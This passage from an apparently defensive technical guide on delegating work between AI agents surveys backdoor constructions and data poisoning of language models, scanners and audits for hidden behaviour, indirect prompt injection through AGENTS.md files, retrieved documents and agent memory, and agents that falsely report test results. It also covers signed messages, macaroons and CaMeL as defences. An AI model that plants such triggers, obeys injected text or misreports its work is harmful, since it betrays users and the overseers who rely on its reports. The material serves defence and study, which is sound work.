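The bound holds only if the successor's inputs come from the same mix as the trials. Suppose the delegator tested 3,000 routing tasks, and in the fourth month a tenth of the work moves to a new kind of timetable problem. The trials included no problems of this kind, so the model could fail at all of them, and the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

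An attacker who chooses which inputs trigger a backdoor can make the bound meaningless. A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10²⁵ phrases, so 3 million random prompts will almost certainly miss it. A clean run is then about as likely with the backdoor as without it. Tests on the project's own files could expose a backdoor that reacts to the library's name alone, but the attacker can add a second condition, such as a date after the handover. The delegator should therefore include prompts that mention dates in the coming six months, though it can't cover every possible condition.

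### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that for some backdoors no feasible amount of testing helps. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. One construction uses digital signatures:

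1. The company generates a private signing key and a public verification key.
2. It adds a signature check to the finished model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message.
3. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise, the model answers as before.

An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model stays as accurate as it was. Anyone who found an input on which the two versions differ would have forged a signature, and seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. The construction works for any model. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of cryptography already depends on this assumption.

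The bank also cannot rely on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

This construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who can only query the model. It isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who can examine the weights, as the delegator can. A second result covers that case, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. In one kind, the company draws these weights so that they conceal a secret direction. Adding this direction to an input flips the sign of every first-layer output, which flips the model's answer.

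Even with all the weights and the training data, nobody can efficiently tell this network from a clean one without solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard. The result for the other kind of network depends on how hard it is to find a hidden pattern in random data. With both backdoors, unlike the signature construction, anyone who has seen how the attacker changed one input can change any other input the same way.

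Neither proof shows that someone could hide such a backdoor in a modern language model, where training adjusts every layer, from an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept. That result still means that a detector guaranteed to work on all neural networks would have to solve those lattice problems, so the delegator shouldn't expect to have such a detector.

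### Removing a backdoor's effect without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares neutralising a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The idea behind such methods comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose the right answer for any number x from 0 to 99 is the last two digits of 7x. A model gets 99 of the 100 inputs right, but an attacker has planted a wrong answer for 27. The user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the model about 88 (27 + 61) and 61. The model answers 16 and 27. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives −11, and adding 100 gives 89, which is the right answer for 27.

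Each question by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the attacker can't make the model detect a question about 27. The planted answer spoils only 2 of the 100 possible random choices, and a majority vote over several choices makes an error even less likely.

The method needs no access to the weights. It relies on the model being right on most ordinary inputs, which testing can confirm, but it makes no assumption about how the model treats the attacker's inputs. It does require a lot of the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have proofs for tasks whose true answers are close to one of these:

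- a linear function, where they correct one answer at a time;
- a polynomial, where they also correct one answer at a time;
- a "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no function, where they produce a whole clean model. This class includes functions that depend on only a few bits of the input, and shallow decision trees.

Nobody has shown that writing a proof or a program is close to any of these, so the method can't clean the third-party model. The successor could imitate the method by rewording prompts and renaming the library in them before sending them. That may break a trigger that depends on exact text, but it comes with no guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a related defence, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered inputs. It works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's own change to the input, and an attacker who knows their size can design the attack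 to get past them.

### Poisoned training data

An honest supplier can also release a model with a backdoor, because someone else may have planted it through *data poisoning*, which means inserting harmful examples into the training data. Language models learn from huge numbers of web pages, and many people can publish or edit those pages.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for large models as for small ones. Large models had seemed harder to poison, because an attacker was expected to need a fixed share of the data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough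 to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

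Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a training run can cause a model to pick up a hidden behavior it doesn't learn from the suspect data alone. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German, even after much longer training. Another copy, trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but not otherwise.

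A more worrying version used examples in which a model games a test under a system prompt with instructions to do so. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, about the same rate as before training. When clean examples made up four fifths of the data, the rate was 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on the poisoned lists alone mostly links German to the task, because the task and the name Michael always occur together. Adding ordinary lists without the name would show that the task isn't the cause, so the model would link German to the name instead. The effect appeared in small models and was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Still, a supplier that tests each data source by training a small model on it alone could approve a source that creates a backdoor in the full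 mixture.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the labels, meaning which response goes with which training input, can't plant a backdoor as secure as the signature backdoor. If training can learn the rule for recognising triggers from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training.

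This result doesn't cover a dishonest supplier, who can edit the weights directly. It also requires examples of triggered inputs, which the delegator won't have before an attack. But it gives the successor a reason to log what the model reads and writes, so that investigators have examples if something goes wrong.

### What detectors find

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on backdoor detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the programme's two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other searches for an input that triggers the backdoor, which takes much more computation but was arguably more successful. Methods developed for images often failed on language.

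The programme also found "natural" trojans, faulty shortcuts that a model learns by itself and that an attacker can exploit like a planted backdoor. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that someone sabotaged the model. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, along with completely removing a known backdoor.

#### Scanners for unknown triggers

The most thoroughly tested scanner for language models comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

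1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. These often contain leaked training examples.
2. It picks out strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and unlike the model's normal output, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
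4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the answers drastically.

The scanner often succeeds after recovering only part of the trigger, because that part can be enough to set off the backdoor. It found more backdoors than two earlier scanners on the same models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the reasoning used for clean test runs, 13 models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%. The last step needs a definition of a drastic change, and the paper gives one for fixed replies and one for insecure code. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component among several and warns that it may miss other types of backdoor.

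One such type of backdoor is triggered by meaning rather than a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to react to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, among other things. They found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead take a second model, which they assume is clean, and train it to match the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the second model never learns it, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. An auditor gets a ranking of suspicious prompts and must still read them to judge whether the model has a backdoor. They also tried an attack designed to defeat this method, but it couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

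False alarms are a problem when the auditor doesn't know how the supplier trained the model. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in the paper, but it also flagged two clean models that differed only in having a learning rate four times lower. Detectors can also fail on particular models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found 23 triggers across six models by feeding a model's output back to it as the next prompt, but found none in Gemma 3.

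#### Audits for hidden behaviour

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it denies when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It did best with a tool that writes many text fragments for the model to continue. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, and they didn't help with the models trained most strongly against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might well do better.

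Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made models that are harder to audit. These models encourage violence in favour of a particular politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views. On ordinary prompts, they behave almost exactly like the original models.

| Test | What the auditor had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Unknown phrase that produces a fixed reply | Detected 36 of 41 backdoors |
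| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Unknown phrase that produces insecure code | Detected 5 of 6 backdoors |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Unknown phrase, topic or mood, in eight models | Top-ten ranking scored 0.30 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and random order gets about 0.02 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Unknown behaviour | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to an unknown politician | 0% of attempts |
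| Lamerton and Roger | The same loyalty, with the politician's name known | 0 to 17% of attempts, depending on method and model |

Telling the auditor which views triggered the behaviour, without naming the politician, left the rate at 0%. Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when the share was higher. The delegator can't do this for the third-party model, because its training data is unknown.

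#### Watching the model while it runs

A detector that examines each input as it arrives doesn't need to find the trigger in advance. In 2024, Anthropic built simple detectors that read a model's activations and separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, with no information about the trigger. But Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself and hadn't tried to hide them from such detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on activation patterns. When tested on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors, it still recognised every triggered input.

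Finding a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily let the defender switch off the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features that identified a trigger almost perfectly did not always control the behaviour that followed it.

### What the delegator may claim about the model

Suppose the delegator estimates a 1% chance of a backdoor before any scan, and the scanner detects 88% of fixed-reply backdoors. If every plausible backdoor were of that type, a clean scan would reduce the chance to about 0.12%. If half of the plausible backdoors were of a kind the scanner never finds, the chance would fall only to about 0.56%. An attacker who targets this handover would choose a kind the scanner never finds, so a clean scan is hardly any evidence against a targeted attack.

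The handover record can therefore make three claims about the third-party model, provided the tests and scans come out clean:

- The weights are the ones the supplier released.
- Reviewers found no serious failure in 3,000 independent tasks from the project's last three months. With 95% confidence, the rate of failures they would recognise is below 0.1% on tasks of this kind, as long as nobody chooses the inputs to cause one.
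- A named version of a named scanner found no backdoor with a fixed phrase, on a stated date.

The record should list the training data as unknown, along with whether the model has other backdoors. It shouldn't state a failure rate of one in a million or describe the model as safe.

How far the successor should trust the model depends on what it uses the model for. It can freely use proof drafts that have been checked, but someone else needs to review the model's code before release. Another model can help with the review, though it may have the same blind spots. When the work moves to a new kind of task, the successor should test the model separately on tasks of that kind. If 100 trials produce no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%.

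The search index is the hardest use to defend, because anyone who can add documents to the store could put a trigger in the model's input. For searches that affect a release, such as one for known objections to a proof, the successor should also run an ordinary keyword search, which doesn't use the model.

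## Judge retrieved documents and reports from other agents

A keyword search avoids the third-party model's index, but it still returns whatever people and agents have put in the document store. The methods for checking the plugin's files don't show whether those documents are true. A design note can be exactly what the lead developer wrote and signed in March and still be wrong, because the developer made a mistake or the code changed in April.

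A false document can mislead any reader. When the reader is a language model, a document can also act as a command.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Ordinary software separates programs from data, so a word processor can display a letter full of orders without carrying them out. A language model receives its standing instructions, the current task and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. *Prompt injection* is an attack that places text in the model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model will read later, instead of sending it to the model directly. For instance, a test log in the document store could end with an instruction for agents to skip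 the late-delivery test before the next release.

Many coding agents are designed to start by reading and obeying AGENTS.md, a file in their working folder that contains a project's rules. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how two Linux projects use this file to catch AI-written contributions that no person has reviewed. NetworkManager's version instructs agents to include the rare word "biblioklept" in every message they write for the project, and automated checks then search for it.

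Attackers can use the same obedience. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October, the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the machine's downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but a text file triggers no such warning. When the company tested the file on an isolated machine, OpenAI's Codex installed and ran the package. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

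Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file there without a click, but not that the attacker did it this way. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures, such as its estimate that about half of its customers run agents in that folder.

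### From the document store into the model

A document doesn't need a special filename to reach the successor, because the search system delivers it:

1. Software cuts each document into passages.
2. The third-party model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. These vectors make up the search index.
3. When the successor asks a question, the model converts the question into a vector too, and the software finds the few passages with the closest vectors.
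4. Those passages go into the successor's input, next to the question.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "Does the solver handle one-way streets?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), an accurate design note has (0.6, 0.8), and a note about invoices has (1, 0). To measure closeness, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The design note scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the invoice note scores 0.8. An attacker can outscore both by starting a false document with the question itself, which puts the document's vector close to (0.8, 0.6) and its score close to 1.

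An attack called PoisonedRAG used this trick in 2024. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering questions from retrieved passages. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains that the false text must both rank among the top results and lead the model to the attacker's answer. Five such texts per question were enough for high success rates on several benchmarks. In a later reproduction, the success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But the original attack worked in collections of millions of texts, so the store's 40,000 documents are not much protection by themselves.

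Later attacks need fewer planted documents or get past more defences. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks with a single document per question. Many search systems now have a second model re-sort the candidates before the best ones reach the reader, but *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) concludes that this safeguard is insufficient, though useful. An attacker can also hide the right document by flooding the store with irrelevant ones that push it out of the results. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence against false passages but excludes flooding, because a filter can only remove what the search has returned.

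An attacker with access to the index could change the vectors without adding or changing any documents, so the documents' hashes would still match. Many agents also keep a *memory*, a set of notes that they write in one session and read in later ones, and a false claim can get into those notes from anything the agents read.

In the hypothetical handover, the delegator also leaves a summary of its three months of work. If the delegator believed a false document in the second month, the summary may repeat that document's claim in the delegator's own words and under its signature, with no sign of where the claim came from.

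### How often poisoned memory works

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that normally answered 91 to 97% of questions correctly. With poisoned entries in their memory and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer in 55 to 67% of cases. Entries that came from other agents or from tools did more damage than entries that came from users, which is a risk for a successor that depends on both agents and tools.

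Those rates assume the false entry is already in memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also measures the earlier steps. The attacker controls one document and uses it to try to make an assistant store a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must then retrieve that memory in a later conversation and act on it.

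The success of false memories meant to change an agent's actions depended heavily on how closely the later task was related to the memory. In related tasks, the memory system retrieved the false entry 94 to 98% of the time, and agents that were shown it acted on it in 60 to 89% of cases. In unrelated tasks, the system retrieved it only 13 to 18% of the time. The full attack succeeded in 3 to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. An attacker who targets the optimisation library can easily guess many of the successor's tasks.

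One defence puts markers around all outside text and tells the model not to form memories from anything between them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on six models that were current in the spring. The table shows how often each model stored the false memory:

| Model | No defence | Outside text marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 0% |
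| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 40.5% |

The defence needs almost no extra resources and sometimes works very well, but the delegator has to test it on the model that the successor uses. An attacker who knows the defence can also adapt to it. With a different defence, an optimised warning in the model's instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored only 6.2% of false memories about preferences and behaviour. After the attacker tuned the attack text against that warning, the rate rose to 64.6%.

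For a six-month project, it also matters how long one planted text keeps working. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one text to one tool result, then had agents continue with ordinary tasks, testing five memory systems. The agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in a later session in 15 to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After an AI rewrote the text to suit each system, the range was 30 to 71%. The text had less effect when memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. It then influenced at most about 5% of later tasks, though with one system it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

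Deleting the original entry may not end the attack. When an agent follows a planted instruction and records what it did, the new entry can repeat the instruction and make it look like established practice. In one memory system, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the rewritten text got it at least partly from these newer entries.

Summaries don't reliably remove the problem either. One of the five systems stores only the facts that a model extracts from each session, much like the delegator's summary. Before the rewriting, some form of the planted text got into its memory in 61% of runs, compared with about 98% for the other four. After the rewriting, the rate for this system rose to 77%.

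### Reports that something was done

The document store also contains test logs and reports from other agents, such as "the full test suite passed on version 3.2". The successor didn't see the event being reported. A signature shows which agent made the claim, but not whether the event happened. Agents can make false reports without being malicious. Language models sometimes report successful tool calls that never took place, and a prompt injection can make an honest agent repeat an attacker's false claim.

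In October, Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposed *Proof-Carrying Messages*. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, but a log record takes the place of the formal proof:

1. Each tool call goes to a *signer*, a service that the agent can't control. The signer holds all the keys and records the call in a log to which the agent cannot write. Like Sigstore's log, this one is a tree of hashes.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, so the agent never gets to describe the result itself.
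3. The agent writes its message, attaches the log records that support each claim, and asks the signer to sign everything together.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records, and labels each claim proven, unproven or failed.

An agent's claim is proven only if someone else made the record that supports it. It is unproven if there is no evidence or only the agent's own word, and failed if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't pass verification. Separating unproven claims from failed ones lets a receiver treat an unproven claim as testimony instead of rejecting an honest agent that lacks a record.

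Most of the difficulty is in checking that a record supports the claim it is cited for. A genuine record may show that a test command finished successfully, but `pytest || true` finishes successfully even when tests fail. The protocol therefore accepts only plain commands that start with one of 42 listed test programs. Approvals are also hard to match to claims because agents name their own calls. An agent could ask Alice to approve a harmless file read, name that call "refund-81-approved", and later cite her approval as if it covered a refund. The receiver's software therefore has to look up which action she approved and with which details.

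Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, in which software ran tests, fetched web pages and wrote files, and people approved requests. Of these messages, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, edited records, expired permissions and old messages sent again. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from the software under test. For comparison, Ghosh modelled what a receiver could check under existing protocols, including A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents:

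| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond an ordinary A2A message | 712 |
| The sender's signature, with protection against repeated messages (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Receipts which show that records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed authorisations for purchases (AP2) | 504 |
| RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

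In all ten cases, the record was genuine but out of date. In five of them, a test suite passed, someone changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, a later version had replaced the file that the sender cited. The protocol correctly labelled as unproven all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report. It labelled as proven 76 of the 78 honest claims that had proper evidence.

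The comparison in the table is uneven because Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lie and built the models of the competing protocols from their specifications. AP2 doesn't catch a lie about a test suite because it was made to authorise purchases. An earlier version of Proof-Carrying Messages accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh fixed some of the causes before the final run. The result is good evidence that receivers need a rule linking claims to outside records, but weaker evidence that only 1.4% of new lies would get through.

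The vocabulary is also small. Version 0.1 can express that tests passed, that a person approved something, and that a program reached a server or wrote a file, but it can't express "I searched the literature and found no objection to this proof."

#### Who released an output, and who delegated the work

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) presents a design for a different problem. Suppose the company's agent passes a task to another company's agent, which passes part of it to a third, and the final report is harmful. Investigators want to know which company released that exact text and whether each handover had permission.

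In their design, the software that hosts an agent signs a hash of every output it releases, and the agent never holds the key. Whenever work passes from one company to another, both companies sign the same description of the handover. If only the receiving company signed, a thief who stole its key could claim to be working for any client. Because both must sign, the thief would also need the client's key to forge a handover.

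The prototype rejected all 27,000 altered histories in its tests. In a live test with a small language model, the complete path took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any evidence. Liu and Yu stress that if an attacker controls what an agent writes, the host will sign the attacker's text. Their records can show who released a false test report, but showing that the report is false requires a record of the test itself, such as the one in a Proof-Carrying Message.

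### Something has to observe the event

Both designs depend on a component that observes an event before any cryptography applies to it. In Proof-Carrying Messages, this is the signer together with the program that runs the tools, and in Liu and Yu's design, it is the hosting software. Hashes and signatures can then preserve the observation for any number of receivers, even if it is mistaken or dishonest.

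The observer should therefore be somewhere the agents and the cloud provider can't reach. If the signer ran on the rented GPU server, whoever controlled the server could invent both a test run and its record, so the company should run the signer on its own hardware. Tests that decide whether a release goes out should also run elsewhere, because a program that runs them on the rented server would still depend on it.

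The observer also records only what it can detect. A program can detect that a test command succeeded, but not whether someone has edited the test settings so that no meaningful test ran. For a judgement such as "this proof has no known objections", a log can show which searches the agent ran and what they returned. This helps a reviewer retrace the work but doesn't establish the judgement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, so a complete history of an agent's steps doesn't justify its conclusion. The paper's survey of 71 works also found few systems that report protecting their records against tampering, so the delegator can't assume that an ordinary agent log is protected.

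### Rules for the document store

The delegator should set up the store so that the successor can judge each item when it needs it:

1. *Record the source of each item.* When something enters the store, separate software should record its hash, who added it, and where it came from. The contributor shouldn't be able to edit this record. In the delegator's summary, every claim needs a link to the document behind it. If an attacker turns out to have used someone's account, the successor can then find everything that came from it, including later notes that repeat its claims.
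2. *Separate facts from instructions.* The successor should take instructions only from a short list of files that the delegator has reviewed and signed. The program that checks the plugin's hashes should check these files too, and the successor should start in a folder that only the project can write to. Text from the store should arrive between markers that name its source and label it as untrusted. When the successor needs only a version number, the software should pass on only the number, which can be wrong but has no room for a command.
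3. *Require independent sources for costly decisions*, such as publishing a release or changing a theorem statement. The successor should count origins, not documents. If a design note calls a package safe because the plugin's tool server did, the note and the server are one source. Two agents that read the same poisoned page are also one source.
4. *Date everything.* The software should record when each item arrived, and notes about the code should name the version they describe, so that the successor can spot advice about a function that no longer exists. But it shouldn't simply prefer the newest document. *KEPo* (2026) found that models tend to believe false text that poses as an update of older knowledge. When a new document contradicts an old one, the successor should check the code or the original source.
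5. *Recheck a sample.* The successor should regularly pick documents at random, compare them with their original sources, and rerun the tests behind some of the reports. It should treat reports without an outside record as leads to follow up.

As with the rented server's output, random checks work well against carelessness but will probably miss a single planted item. So the successor should also recheck every document that a release depends on and rerun the tests on the exact version it is about to publish.

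## Limit what an unverified resource can do

Some of what the successor relies on will stay unverified, however carefully the delegator checks. The delegator can still limit what these resources can do, so that a guarantee holds even if one of them is hostile. For example, if the plugin's script works only on a copy of the repository, the original survives an attempt to delete it, even if nobody has found the malicious line.

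A resource's *authority* is what it is technically able to do. An agent told never to delete files still has the authority to delete them until someone removes its write access. Under the basic design rule, *least privilege*, each program gets only the authority its job requires, and the system refuses anything not explicitly allowed.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege is not enough if a program can use authority meant for one job while doing another. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the company had given the compiler permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the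 compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

A *confused deputy* is a program that holds authority from two parties and uses one party's authority for the other's purposes. Hardy finds all the obvious fixes awkward. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in the system folder, because some people have good reasons to write there. A list of forbidden names needs updating whenever someone adds a sensitive file. The company tried a command for switching between the compiler's two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two.

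Hardy's solution is the *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler's output to it.

The successor could easily become a confused deputy, because the delegator gives it permission to publish releases and it also reads documents by other people, any of which may contain a prompt injection. Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler, which used each one for a fixed purpose. A language model chooses how to use its permissions each time, and a document can influence that choice. The delegator therefore has to limit both how much documents can influence the successor and what the successor could do if deceived.

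### Permissions that can only shrink

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a practical form of capability for online services. A *macaroon* is a list of conditions signed with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key. Holders can add conditions but cannot remove them.

Suppose the company lets the successor spend $500 on extra machines for checking proofs. Write H(key, text) for the keyed hash. The company's payment service keeps a secret root key, and the permission then passes through three pairs of hands:

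1. The service computes s₁ = H(root key, "token 17") and s₂ = H(s₁, "total at most $500"). It gives the successor both texts and s₂.
2. The successor asks a subagent to rent one machine. It computes s₃ = H(s₂, "total at most $50") and s₄ = H(s₃, "supplier: Cloud B"), and passes on all the texts with s₄, but not s₂.
3. The subagent leaves the payment to a small purchasing program. At two o'clock it computes s₅ = H(s₄, "before 15:00 today") and passes on the texts with s₅.

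When an order arrives, the payment service recomputes the chain from its root key, compares the result with s₅, and checks that the order meets every condition. A hijacked purchasing program can't drop the time limit, because it would need s₄, and nobody knows a practical way to compute s₄ from s₅. It can add "total at most $5,000", but the $50 condition still applies.

The payment service also has to track how much has been spent with each token. If it checked each order separately, the program could place ten orders of $50. It must count every payment against the limits higher up the chain as well, or the successor could give twenty subagents $50 each and spend $1,000.

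A condition can also require recent proof from another service. For example, the successor could be allowed to publish a version only if the company's approval service approved that exact version within the last ten minutes. The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can verify them, because verification needs the root key. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant without this limitation. A thief can also use a stolen macaroon as long as its conditions are met, which is a good reason to set short time limits.

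### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A macaroon limits what the successor can request, whatever the reason. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, limits how untrusted text can influence the agent's actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends his earlier design, which divides an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the tool calls but reads only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

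Suppose someone asks the agent to send the latest test report to the customer named in the meeting notes.

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model extract the customer's address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from, so the address carries a label that links it to the notes.
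3. Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a policy. This one might allow emails to known customers and ask a person about any other address.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the notes. The instruction can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. Willison's original design would then have sent the report to that address, but CaMeL's policy check prevents this.

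#### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, combines 97 tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel with 35 goals for an attacker. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But when Garby, Gordon and Sands later ran the 16 banking tasks three times each for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of the 48 runs with its policies on, compared with 32 to 34 with them off. Separating the two models therefore reduces task completion fairly little, and the policies account for most of the loss.

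CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that people who must approve many actions will start approving everything.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a variable when the program changes it, but not when the program could have changed it and didn't. Suppose a plan sets "rich" to yes, then changes it to no if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, "rich" stays yes and carries no secrecy label, so the plan can email an outsider because "rich" is yes. CaMeL also treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

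Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label through every step, with proofs in Lean that the labels restrict the flow of information as intended. A plan may make explicit exceptions, such as accepting an amount from an invoice, but the model has to write them before it reads the invoice. On the banking tasks, this recovered most of what CaMeL's policies had cost:

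| System | Runs completed with GPT-5.2, of 48 | Runs completed with MiMo-v2.5, of 48 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 | 0 of 588 |
| LLMbda agent | 36 | 31 | 2 of 864 |

There were only 16 different tasks, so the differences between the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking can't solve this case, because the user had authorised the agent to base the payment on the file's contents.

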